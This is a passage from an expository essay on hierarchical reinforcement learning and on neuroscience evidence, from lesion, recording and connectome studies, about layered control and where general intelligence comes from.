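In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures success. It uses this experience to adjust its policy, the rule it follows to choose an action in each state, so that it earns more reward over time. A flat learner chooses one elementary action at a time, such as a single motor command. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher level picks a skill or subgoal and a lower level picks the elementary actions that carry it out.

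Such a skill is called an option. Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, define an option by the situations in which it can start, the policy it follows, and the probability that it stops in each situation. "Chop the onion" can start when an onion is on the board and a knife is in the gripper. Its policy moves the blade, and it stops when the pieces are small enough. A subgoal specifies only the result, "onion in small pieces", and leaves the method to the lower level.

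A common teaching example is a taxi that must learn to drive, pick up a passenger and drop the passenger off. An agent can learn these three skills separately and then run them in order. Learning the whole trip as one string of steering and braking commands would take much longer.

### Exploration, credit assignment and transfer

The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) explains how skills can help with three basic difficulties of learning from experience.

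Exploration is the problem of finding anything worth learning from. An agent that picks every action at random mostly retraces its steps. After 100 random steps in a long corridor, it is typically about 10 steps from where it started. If it instead picks a random direction and keeps to it for ten steps at a time, it typically ends up about 32 steps away after the same 100 steps. Subgoals also help by giving the agent intermediate successes that are easier to reach than the final one.

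Credit assignment means working out which decisions caused a result. Suppose a stew made with 10,000 motor commands is too salty. A flat learner has to trace the fault through all of them, and in the simplest methods, information about the fault moves back only one decision with each pass. A layered learner can first look through a few dozen steps, find that "add salt" ran twice, and leave the other skills unchanged.

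Transfer is the gain that matters most for general intelligence. *Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies* (2023) gives an example with 450 positions divided among five similar rooms. The cost of learning grows with the square of the number of positions:

- One learner for the whole space: 450² = 202,500
- A learner for each room, plus one that chooses between rooms: 5 × 90² + 5² = 40,525
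- One learner that reuses what it learned in a single room: 90² + 5² = 8,125

Splitting the task cuts the learning required to a fifth, and reusing behaviour across rooms cuts it to a fifth again, leaving about 1/25 of the original. The second saving would disappear if every room needed different behaviour.

Reuse works best when each layer ignores information irrelevant to its task. In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026) describe a walking robot that learns from recordings. The only recording of the robot at one location in one pose shows it fidgeting. A second recording shows a good choice of direction from the same location in another pose, and a third shows good leg movements from the same pose at another location. The upper layer ignores pose, so it can copy the direction from the second recording. The lower layer ignores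 location, so it can copy the leg movements from the third. Together they produce a good action that nobody recorded in that situation. A flat learner that treats each combination of location and pose as separate can copy only the fidgeting.

This generalisation is modest, since both halves of the answer were already in the recordings, but it is more than the ten thousand frozen specialists could do.

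### How many samples a learner needs

Some theorists measure the saving by sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment that suffice to learn a nearly optimal policy. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set out formulas for an agent that must learn to reach any of a set of goals. For a flat learner,

*N* ∝ *S* × *G* × *A* / ((1 − *γ*)³ × *ε*²)

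For a learner with two layers,

*N* ∝ *S* × *G* × *K* / ((1 − *γⁿ*)³ × *ε*²) + *S* × *K* × *A* × *n*³ / *ε*²

The first term covers the upper layer, which learns which skill to use, and the second covers the lower layer, which learns to perform the skills. The symbols are:

- *N*: the number of samples that suffice, with a fixed high probability
- ∝: "is proportional to"
- *S*, *G* and *A*: the numbers of states, goals and elementary actions
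- *K*: the number of skills
- *n*: the number of steps a skill lasts
- *γ* (gamma): the discount factor, between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses value with each step of delay
- *ε* (epsilon): the largest acceptable shortfall from the best possible expected total of discounted rewards

For example, a problem might have 1,000 goals, 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 skills that each last 10 steps. Both formulas contain *S*/*ε*², so the comparison can leave that term out. The flat learner then needs 1,000 × 10 / 0.01³, or 10 billion units.

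| Learner | Upper layer | Lower layer | Total | Compared with flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | none | none | 10 billion | the same |
| Layered, 10 skills | 11.4 million | 0.1 million | 11.5 million | about 870 times fewer |
| Layered, 8,700 skills | 9.95 billion | 0.09 billion | 10.0 billion | about the same |
| Layered, 10 billion skills | 11.4 million billion | 0.1 million billion | 11.5 million billion | about 1.15 million times more |

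Nearly all of the saving in the second row comes from the shorter horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, the flat learner effectively looks about 100 decisions ahead, while the upper layer looks only about 10.5 ahead because each of its decisions covers ten steps. The formula cubes the horizon, so a roughly tenfold reduction becomes a several-hundredfold one.

In the last row, the designer builds a separate skill for every possible sequence. With ten actions available at each of ten steps, there are 10¹⁰ sequences. The upper layer would always have the right one available, but it would have to choose among 10 billion skills at every decision. In this example, the advantage of layering is gone by about 8,700 skills, fewer than one in a million of the possible sequences.

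Each formula gives an upper limit for an idealised problem with a finite number of states, and leaves out constants that may differ between the two learners. The figure of 870 is therefore a ratio between two guarantees, not a predicted saving. Drappo and colleagues derive bounds on the reward that a learner loses while it learns, and these give a much smaller ratio. If ready-made ten-step skills turn a 100-step task into ten decisions, and there are as many skills as actions, the bounds imply that the layered learner needs about a tenth as many attempts to reach the same average loss. Only experiments that remove the layers can show how much real learners save.

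### What a flat learner could do anyway

Klissarov and colleagues point out that a flat policy, which uses only elementary actions, can always be optimal in a fully observed environment, where the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. Layers may make a good policy much easier to find, but they cannot produce any behaviour that a flat policy could not.

Layering can also rule out good behaviour. In the survey's example, a robot trained to open doors meets one that sticks. An unusual push and jiggle would open it, but the robot may never try that if its upper layer can only call the standard skill. The locking lid of the pressure cooker poses the same problem. Even without surprises, the best layered policy can fall short of the best policy overall. Suppose a room has two exits and the lower layer learns to leave by the nearer one. If the far exit leads to a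 much shorter route, the agent will leave the room quickly but take longer to reach its destination.

The robot cannot observe everything in a kitchen, such as whether there are onions in a closed cupboard, so it needs a memory of what it saw earlier. But a flat learner can have a memory too.

The saving still matters, because a robot can only practise so much, and a task that would take a flat learner 800 years is impractical. But the theory weakens the idea that stacking by itself produces general intelligence. The stack would have to let the robot learn later tasks with less practice, and whether it does depends on the stack's skills.

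### Where good skills come from

The most encouraging result is for learners that find skills in one set of tasks and use them in another. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) studies mazes with four rooms. Movement inside the rooms is the same in every maze, but the gates between them may be open or closed. The algorithm looks for places where the same action has different results in different training mazes. Those places are the exits, and "go to this exit" becomes a skill.

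Chua and colleagues prove that, for one family of tasks, a learner without the hierarchy can lose exponentially more reward while learning a new task than one that has it. The gap grows as 2^(*H*/2), where *H* is the number of steps in an attempt. That factor is 1,024 at 20 steps and about a million at 40. This is a strong argument for layers because the tasks are new and the learner finds the skills without an engineer's help.

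The guarantee holds only if the training tasks are varied enough to reveal every exit and the inside of each room stays the same. A new recipe that uses familiar steps in a new order is like a maze with different gates. The pressure cooker is harder because it changes what happens inside a step the robot had already mastered.

Outside such tidy families, a learner can easily end up with bad skills. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes two opposite failures in existing methods. Some methods merge skills that should be separate. If a method groups targets by how long they take to reach, "two metres left" and "two metres right" may become one skill, although they need opposite movements. Other methods separate skills that should be merged, so the learner has to learn "two metres left" once in the kitchen and again in the hall. A good set of skills records what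 each one achieves and keeps only the differences that affect the next action.

Searching for skills also takes computation and sometimes extra practice. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the benefits of a hierarchy outweigh the effort of finding it, and over what period. A robot that will cook for years can take a long time to learn chopping, but one that will cook a single dinner might do better to learn the task directly. Skills that fit the task badly can also make exploration worse than having no skills.

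Training both layers at once creates another problem, because the upper layer has to plan with skills that keep changing. Its estimate that chopping takes ten minutes is out of date once the lower layer can do it in four. Drappo and colleagues deal with this by training one layer while the other stays fixed, then swapping, with each round twice as long as the one before.

Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues let both layers learn in parallel in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026). When rewards are rare and the agent has a goal to reach, they prove an upper bound on the number of attempts that is lower than the bound for a comparable flat algorithm. In their set-up, the saving grows with the number of rooms or other large units in the environment. The proof needs two conditions, which roughly require that a nearly perfect version of a skill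 has nearly the same effects as the perfect version. Chopping an onion may meet them, since a slightly clumsy cut still leaves it in pieces, but locking a pressure cooker may not, because an almost locked lid can have very different consequences from a locked one.

### Speed and accuracy

A separate argument for layers applies even to a system that has finished learning. Nerves and muscles are either quick or precise but rarely both, yet people move quickly and precisely. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019) examines this with a driving task based on mountain biking. Participants had to correct immediately for bumps and also follow changes in the trail's direction. The experimenters varied the delay and accuracy of the steering wheel to imitate different kinds of nerve cell.

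In the resulting theory, a fast, inaccurate reflex loop corrects for bumps, and a slow, accurate planning loop follows the trail. The total error is the sum of the two loops' errors, so a system can improve each loop for its own job.

An invented example shows why combining a fast loop with a slow one works. Suppose the fast loop responds in 0.05 seconds and leaves an error of 3 cm, while the slow loop responds in 0.5 seconds and leaves an error of 1 cm. A bump pushes the bike sideways at 40 cm a second until a loop responds, but the rider sees a bend early enough that the delay doesn't matter.

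| Control | Error from the bump | Error in the bend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loop only | 2 + 3 = 5 cm | 3 cm | 8 cm |
| Slow loop only | 20 + 1 = 21 cm | 1 cm | 22 cm |
| Fast loop for bumps, slow loop for bends | 5 cm | 1 cm | 6 cm |

*Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off is a diversity sweet spot* applies similar reasoning to reaching for a target, which takes longer when the target is small or far away. It explains how a mixture of different components can be both fast and accurate even when each component is slow or inaccurate.

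Robots face a similar trade-off. Signals travel faster through wires than through nerves, but a large neural network may still take too long to choose an action when a knife is slipping. This is a good reason to put a small, fast controller beneath a large, slow one. A single general model with a reflex layer below it would gain the same advantage, so the need for speed is not a reason to make the large controller narrow.

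## Evidence from brain injury that the brain has layers

The oldest evidence that the brain has layers comes from injuries. A lesion study compares what people or animals can do with and without a particular part of the brain. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage removes one ability but spares another. The two abilities then depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

A single dissociation can mislead, because the lost ability may have been the more demanding one. Suppose every task draws on one pool of 100 units of brain capacity, and that planning a dinner takes 70 units and chopping an onion takes 50. An injury that shrinks the pool to 60 ruins the planning and spares the chopping, although this brain has no separate planner. No injury to it could ruin the chopping and spare the planning. In a double dissociation, some patients lose only the first ability and others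 lose only the second, which a single pool cannot explain. *Brenda Milner*, an account of the neuropsychologist's work, reports a double dissociation among her patients. Those with left frontal damage scored low on verbal fluency but recalled words normally, while those with left temporal damage were fluent but had poor recall.

In a stack, the lower layers should keep working when an upper one fails. An upper layer cannot act without the lower ones, though it may still be able to plan. For example, someone paralysed by a spinal injury can plan a dinner for six and tell a friend how to cook it. This is one half of a double dissociation between planning and movement. The other half requires animals or people who can still move after losing the higher levels.

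### Walking without a forebrain

In 1884 the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson divided the nervous system into lower, middle and higher centres, with the lowest the most automatic. He held that damage to a higher centre returns control to the next one down. Later experiments mostly support this, according to Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*. The more of the brain experimenters removed from the top, the simpler the behaviour that survived:

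| What the experimenters removed | What the animal could still do | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex (the outer sheet of the forebrain) | Search for food, keep up its weight, shiver when cold, fight or escape | Grace, and a good fit between behaviour and circumstances |
| Most of the forebrain | Stand, walk, groom, eat | Complete behaviours that combine these actions |
| Everything above the hindbrain | Most of the component movements | Standing or walking unaided |

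*Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019) quotes a 1938 description of cats without a cortex. In the first days after surgery, a cat that walked into a corner kept butting its head against the wall and escaped only by accident. Later it turned aside as soon as its whiskers touched an obstacle.

If the cut is lower, some cats walk only when an experimenter applies a current, which can be weak, to a small area of the midbrain called the mesencephalic locomotor region. Noga and Whelan (2022), in *The Mesencephalic Locomotor Region*, report similar regions in lampreys, skates, rodents, pigs, monkeys and people. The command from above can therefore be as simple as "walk", because circuits further down control when each muscle contracts.

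Some of those circuits are in the spinal cord. In one type of experiment, researchers immobilise a cat so that its legs do not move or send back sensations, then record the nerve signals that would normally drive the muscles. *Hind limb motoneurons activity during fictive locomotion or scratching induced by pinna* notes that most of the walking pattern remains. People seem to have similar circuits. *Automaticity of walking* describes work by Dimitrijevic and colleagues with adults whose spinal cords no longer carried any signals past an injury. Non-rhythmic electrical stimulation made their legs move as if stepping.

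*Biological data questions the support of the self inhibition required for pattern* disputes the idea of a built-in rhythm generator. Engineers have built purely mechanical walkers that need only an outside push, so a moving treadmill might keep a cat's legs going in the same way. That cannot explain the immobilised cats, whose legs were still. The paper also suggests that earlier walking had trained the spinal network to produce the pattern, which is harder to rule out. Either way, basic stepping does not need the forebrain.

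The lower circuits that form the bottom layer are also quite adaptable, although only at stepping. Lyakhovetskii, Merkulyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneous bidirectional hindlimb locomotion in decerebrate cats*, put cats without a working forebrain on a treadmill with two belts running in opposite directions. With spinal stimulation, the cats stepped forward with one hind leg and backward with the other.

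### Practised skills without the motor cortex

Walking is largely innate, so it reveals little about where the brain keeps the skills it learns. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) studied a learned skill in rats, which earned water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats took 10,000 to 15,000 trials to learn the timing, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). Each developed its own routine to fill the gap between presses, and one routine involved scratching the wall.

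The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex, the part of the cortex most closely tied to movement, on both sides of the brain. The rats performed their old routines on the first day back. Slides on the work, *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* (Ölveczky, 2015), report a significant effect in only 1 of 11 animals. However, rats lesioned before training never learned the task, even after months of practice. They could press the lever normally, but their timing remained erratic. The slides compare 11 of these rats with 15 intact ones.

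The learned routine depends instead on the striatum, the main input area of a group of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced about half of the motor cortex neurons that connect to it. Untrained rats then failed to master the task within 30,000 trials, whereas all six control rats mastered it, after about 18,600 trials on average. Silencing the same connection in trained rats made no difference. Silencing the input from the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex, made trained rats lose their routines and go back to ordinary lever pressing.

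Ölveczky's group compares the motor cortex to a tutor for the circuits below it. In the rats, it helps those circuits learn a skill that they can then perform without it. The upper layers of the dinner robot, by contrast, only pass down goals. Merel and colleagues call the engineering equivalent of this tutoring amortised control, in which one system works out a movement and another learns to reproduce it with less computation. In a stack of finished narrow AIs, the higher layers would not teach the lower ones in this way.

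The division of labour also depends on how the animal practises. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, trained rats to press three levers in a set order. Six rats practised a single sequence until it was automatic, and five of them recovered their earlier performance within days of losing the motor cortex. Another seven learned to follow lights that showed which lever to press next, and then to repeat the sequence from memory. After the same lesion, their success rate fell to about chance (1 in 12) and had not recovered a month later. They could still press individual levers without difficulty, but they could no longer put familiar movements into a new order on request.

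Another result suggests that the boundary between layers is not fixed. Rats that practised an automatic sequence alongside the flexible task needed the motor cortex for both. Mizes and colleagues suggest that the lower circuits can take over a sequence only if each movement reliably predicts the next, which is not the case when rats practise the same movements in many orders. An engineer who permanently assigned "press three levers" to the bottom layer would be copying a division that rats have only under certain conditions.

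The timed-lever result does not apply to every skill or every species. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) reports that mice need the cortex to perform a learned reach-and-grasp movement. Ölveczky's explanation is that fine control of the paw requires the motor cortex, whereas the timed lever task does not. Species differ even more. *A robust role for motor cortex* recounts that damage to the motor cortex often leaves people with lasting weakness or paralysis. Monkeys recover the ability to walk, climb and reach, but not full control of individual fingers. Rats without a motor cortex can cross a stable obstacle course but have trouble when an obstacle gives way, which is closer to the pressure cooker problem than anything in the lever experiments.

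### Good test scores and disorganised lives

The evidence for a separate top layer comes from people, and from far fewer cases. The best known is EVR, an accountant whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Surgeons had removed a large tumour along with tissue from the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* reports that EVR was happily married and a community leader before the operation. Afterwards EVR went through two divorces in two years, drifted between jobs and went bankrupt in a risky business venture. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that choosing a restaurant could take EVR two hours or more.

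Yet EVR's IQ was over 130. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox. A Scoping Review* reports that EVR also scored highly on verbal fluency and other tests of executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control their behaviour. The review discusses EVR as an example of a gap between knowing and doing. Some patients with frontal damage can describe a sensible way to carry out a task but fail to follow it in real life. This may be because office tests, unlike everyday life, have clear rules and an examiner who says when to begin.

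In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) designed tests to leave more of the organising to the patient. In the multiple errands test, participants went to a shopping street in London with a list of small jobs, such as buying a brown loaf and finding information for a postcard, and had to follow rules such as spending as little as possible. A second test, held indoors, asked them to divide their time among six simple tasks. The three patients, all with frontal injuries, did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal function. But all three had severe difficulty with the new tests, and they typically spent too long on one task.

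Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argue that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back later without a cue from their surroundings. At four on Friday, the dinner robot has to act on its earlier plan to put the stew on the stove, with nothing in the kitchen to cue it. A middle layer that only reacts to what it senses would keep wiping the worktop instead of starting the stew.

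These patients complete the dissociation between planning and movement, but four people are little evidence for a general theory. Frontal damage does not always have such effects. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes eight years of tests on a person with severe damage to one frontal lobe, whose thinking and social behaviour remained largely normal. Only tests that combined several tasks, along with brain stimulation, showed that E.L.'s brain was compensating for the injury. EVR's difficulties also went well beyond planning, and included changes in personality, a disregard for social conventions and poor judgement about money and people. Describing the damaged tissue as a module for long-term goals would leave out much of what EVR lost.

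### A design shared with robots

Prescott and colleagues compare the vertebrate brain with Brooks's layered robots, using the rat's defences against danger as their main example. Each level responds to a different kind of threat:

- The spinal cord pulls a paw away from a hot surface.
- The hindbrain tenses the body at a sudden noise.
- The midbrain selects a response to a visible threat, partly by distance. A wild rat typically freezes when the threat is more than 10 metres away, flees at 5 to 10 metres if it can, and attacks at very close range.
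- The amygdala, in the forebrain, learns that a harmless signal such as a light predicts a shock.
- The frontal cortex can hold back a learned fear once the signal no longer predicts harm.

Prescott and colleagues recount an experiment that provides evidence for the last level. Animals learned to fear a tone that came before a shock. The experimenters then turned the shock off, and the fear faded over several weeks. When the experimenters damaged part of the frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength the next time the tone sounded. The memory had apparently stayed in the amygdala while a higher level blocked its effects. A higher layer in one of Brooks's robots could block a lower one in much the same way.

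The resemblance has limits because signals in the brain also run upwards and form loops, which can make it hard to say which level is in control. The basal ganglia do not fit the vertical arrangement at all, since they connect with levels from the brainstem to the cortex. Prescott and colleagues propose that they act as a central switch, which receives competing signals from systems all over the brain and lets the strongest one control the muscles.

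A central switch of this kind reduces the number of connections the brain needs. If each of *n* competing systems inhibited every other directly, the brain would need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. With a switch it needs only 2*n*, one to the switch and one back for each system. For 50 systems, that is 100 connections instead of 2,450. The switch looks like a biological router, but it selects the system with the strongest bid, which may be the wrong one. Sperber's competing modules have the same weakness.

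Merel and colleagues make the same comparison starting from engineering. They draw six design principles from AI research on controlling simulated bodies and robots, then look for them in the nervous system. They find good matches for several, including that different levels receive different information, that lower levels can work partly on their own, and that commands act on groups of joints instead of single muscles. The similarity between the engineered and evolved solutions is a good reason to think that layers suit the control of a body. But Merel and colleagues do not review the frontal areas above the motor cortex, which handle planning and reasoning, so their comparison supports the lower part of the proposed stack much better than the top.

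### The triune brain

In a popular theory that takes the idea of layers much further, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that people have a reptile brain for instinct, an early mammal brain for emotion, and a newer mammal brain for language and planning. He thought these had evolved one after another and remained semi-independent, each with "its own special intelligence", according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*. If that were true, evolution would have built intelligence in roughly the way proposed for the AI stack, by finishing one system and adding a more intelligent one on top.

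*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) explains that neurobiologists discredited this picture long ago, although it is still common in psychology textbooks. The supposedly reptilian basal ganglia were already present in the earliest jawed fish. Prescott and colleagues note that all classes of vertebrates share the same main brain divisions, including a forebrain, and that this plan is at least 400 million years old. The mammalian neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, probably developed from a region that earlier vertebrates had. Forebrains also expanded separately in birds and in some sharks, so brain evolution was not a single progression from fish to people.

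The lesion results do not depend on MacLean's account of how the brain evolved. Prescott and colleagues distinguish the claim that a brain works in layers from the claim that it evolved by adding them, since layers might exist because they are efficient and robust. The error in MacLean's account matters more to anyone who wants to copy the way brains evolved. Brooks finished each layer before adding another, but the lower parts of the brain kept evolving as the upper parts changed. Building a stack from separately finished systems is therefore a poor copy of that process, even if the stack resembles how brains work.

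### Separate levels are not necessarily narrow

Lesion studies are strong evidence that movement has separable levels of control, and weaker evidence for a separate level that manages long-term goals. They do not show that any of these levels is narrow. The motor cortex helps rats learn new skills, put familiar movements in new orders and deal with unexpected changes underfoot. The basal ganglia appear to select among actions as different as eating and running away. Both have a much broader role than a narrow AI for chopping onions. Prescott and colleagues add that much of the brain's circuitry has several functions.

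The patients' test scores also fit poorly with the idea that intelligence comes from all the levels combined. If the top level added the last part of intelligence, damage to it should have lowered EVR's IQ, but the score stayed above 130 even as EVR became unable to manage everyday life. One possible explanation is that the surgery spared other frontal areas, including parts of the brain networks that researchers link to reasoning about new problems. Another is that IQ tests miss much of what people need intelligence for, such as preparing dinner. Either way, the level that organises a person's goals does not seem to produce the abilities that the tests measure.

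Lesions also cannot show that a set of parts is sufficient, because they only remove parts. Kawai and colleagues showed that rats need the motor cortex to learn the timed presses, but removing it does not reveal how it trains the circuits below it. An engineer would also have to know that to build a machine that learns as those rats did.

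## Evidence from brain recordings and rewiring on where general ability comes from

EVR's test scores suggest that general ability does not come from the part of the brain that organises long-term goals. Neuroscientists disagree about where it does come from. Some credit a network of frontal and parietal regions that directs the rest of the brain, some credit the wiring of the whole brain, and others credit a learning method shared by the whole cortex. If general ability comes from one network, a layered stack needs at least one part that is not narrow. If it comes from the wiring, the connections between layers deserve more attention than the layers themselves. If it comes from a shared learning method, a stack of finished specialists lacks that method and contains only its results.

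### A network for difficult tasks of many kinds

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are working harder. The neuroscientist John Duncan and others used it to find a set of regions that becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task involves words, numbers or locations. Duncan calls it the multiple-demand network. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* places it mainly along the outer surface of the frontal lobes and in a groove of the parietal lobes. The paper also reports activity there in tests of working memory, attention switching, holding back a response and many other unrelated tasks, so these regions are not narrow.

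Duncan thinks the network selects the information and operations that each step of a task requires and assembles them into a "mental program". *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* notes that neurons in the corresponding regions of monkeys' brains change what they represent from one step to the next. When a person cooks, the same neurons might represent the onion during chopping and the heat of the pan a minute later.

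This is closer to the work of the dinner robot's middle layer than its top layer. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) also distinguish the two jobs in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is of little help. Losing it predicts poor scores on several standard frontal-lobe tests but not on a more lifelike task, which fits the patients with frontal-lobe damage who failed at errands despite good test scores.

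### Does damage to the network lower fluid intelligence?

Scans show which regions are active during a task, but some of those regions may not be necessary for it. Woolgar, Duncan and others therefore studied 80 people with damage to a limited area of the cortex. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010) reports that only damage inside the proposed regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence.

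Language regions lie beside the multiple-demand regions, and some theorists regard language as the basis of complex thought, so damage to language regions might have explained the result. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this explanation in the same patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. They used scans of healthy volunteers to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each system, then weighted each patient's damage by those probabilities. If 30% of volunteers used a spot for a demanding memory task, a cubic centimetre of damage there counted as 0.3 cubic centimetres.

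Damage to the multiple-demand system correlated at −0.30 with the change in fluid intelligence, while damage to the language system showed practically no correlation (0.04). For verbal fluency, the number of words a person can produce from a given first letter, the pattern reversed. This double dissociation is good evidence that the multiple-demand damage was not simply a sign of a large injury. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients in how their fluid intelligence changed.

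*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) reports conflicting results from a larger study. In it, 227 patients and 165 healthy people took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test that asks for the missing piece of a geometric pattern. Patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, especially if the damage was on the right, while patients with damage elsewhere did as well as healthy people. Damage to the multiple-demand network did not affect scores, whatever its extent.

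The two groups measured the extent of damage differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Woolgar and colleagues used the volume of damage inside the network, while Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of each lesion that fell inside it. On the percentage measure, a lesion of 2 cubic centimetres entirely inside the network scores 100%, and one of 40 cubic centimetres with half its volume inside scores 50%, although the second destroys ten times as much of the network. The test for the presence of damage also compared groups of very unequal size, with 153 patients who had some damage to the network and only 23 who had none.

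In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) tested 247 patients on two kinds of reasoning. The analogy test showed sets of coloured numbers that followed a rule, such as a steady increase in size, and asked which other set followed the same rule, sometimes in a different feature such as colour. The deduction test included questions without a definite answer. An example would be whether rice takes longer to cook than beans, given only that a stew takes longer than either. Patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage on the analogies and on these indefinite questions. Statistical analysis linked both tests, and Raven's matrices, to one right frontal network.

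The dispute is therefore about which regions matter and how far they extend into the parietal lobes. On either account, a limited part of the brain contributes to many kinds of reasoning, including the kind of analogy needed to solve Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem. This evidence supports a stack that includes a general reasoner much better than one made only of specialists.

### A chain of command in the frontal lobes

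Some neuroscientists think the frontal lobes are themselves organised as a stack. In 2003 Etienne Koechlin and colleagues proposed that regions just in front of the motor cortex select an action to suit a stimulus, regions further forward take the current context into account, and regions further forward still take account of earlier events and instructions.

David Badre and Mark D'Esposito tested a similar idea in 2007 with rules at four levels of abstraction. A simple kitchen rule might be to stir when the timer rings. A more abstract rule would be to stir if the pot is on the left burner but drain it if it is on the right, and an even more abstract rule would swap the two on Fridays. As the rules in the experiments became more abstract, activity moved forward in the frontal lobes. In 2009 Badre, D'Esposito and colleagues reported that frontal damage tended to impair decisions at one level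 and at more abstract levels while sparing simpler ones, which is what we would expect from a stack.

Later work has complicated this order. Ben Crittenden and Duncan made a simple decision harder without making its rule more abstract. They found activity across the multiple-demand network and no sign of a frontal hierarchy, so some of the earlier shifts may have been due to difficulty rather than abstraction. In 2016 Derek Nee and D'Esposito found that the region with the most influence over the others was in the middle of the sequence, not at the front.

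The front of the frontal lobes still seems to matter for demanding thought. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* reports that people with damage there do badly at analogies and at remembering to do what they intended. But if the region that controls the others is in the middle, the frontal lobes give little support to a design that simply stacks planners in order of how far ahead they plan.

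### Wiring across the whole brain

In his network neuroscience theory, the neuroscientist Aron Barbey argues that general ability comes from the organisation of the whole brain rather than from any one part of it. This organisation lets the brain move easily between many patterns of activity. Barbey gives special importance to weak, long-distance connections and to a "small-world" layout, in which neighbouring regions form tight clusters and a few longer links keep any two regions only a few steps apart.

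One common measure of such a layout is global efficiency. In its simplest form it is

*E* = the average of 1/*d* over all pairs of regions,

where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. Six regions joined in a ring have an efficiency of about 0.67. Three more links, each joining a pair of opposite regions, raise it to 0.80 because no region is then more than two steps from any other.

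In *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), Barbey's group tested the theory on 831 healthy young adults, combining maps of the brain's physical wiring with recordings of its activity at rest. People with higher general ability had a stronger small-world layout, and their useful weak connections covered longer distances. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, reports that models of the whole brain predicted ability better than models of any single network, and that the group checked its findings in another 145 people.

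Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025), in *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In 5,937 children, global efficiency and small-worldness had no meaningful relationship with general ability, but the connections of particular regions did predict it, especially how strongly a region was connected within its own cluster. They found the same pattern in 847 adults from the Human Connectome Project, which also supplied Barbey's 831. They used only activity at rest, so the small-world result seems to depend on how researchers construct the network.

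Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, adds that these regional measures had 36–39% of the predictive power of a model that used all 87,000-plus connections. But *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, which used four data sets with over 2,000 people in total, found no link between ability and either efficiency or small-worldness, and no region whose measures consistently predicted ability.

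The largest study, *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026), mapped the physical connections between 85 brain regions in 38,824 people. By one measure of connection strength, 72 of the regions had a significant association with general ability. The effects were small. For whole-brain measures based on the number of traced connections, the median effect was 0.18, so a person one standard deviation above average on these measures would score about 2.7 points higher on an IQ scale. Much of the association may come from having a larger brain. Correcting for the volume of each region reduced the average regional effect from 0.10 to 0.03.

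These studies compare healthy people with one another, so they can miss the role of anything those people all share. If a hundred dinner robots had identical planners but wiring of varying quality, the wiring would predict which robots cook best and the planner would not, even though removing the planner would ruin every dinner. Lesion studies avoid this problem. They show that damage in many places leaves test scores intact, which counts against the idea that ability is spread evenly through the brain.

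An intermediate position fits both kinds of evidence better. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) examined 241 patients and linked lower general ability to damage in a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and in the fibres that connect distant regions. This suggests that general intelligence draws on the connections between regions for language, spatial thinking, working memory and control. If so, an engineer would have to work as hard on what the layers exchange as on the layers themselves.

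### Signals that bypass the hierarchy

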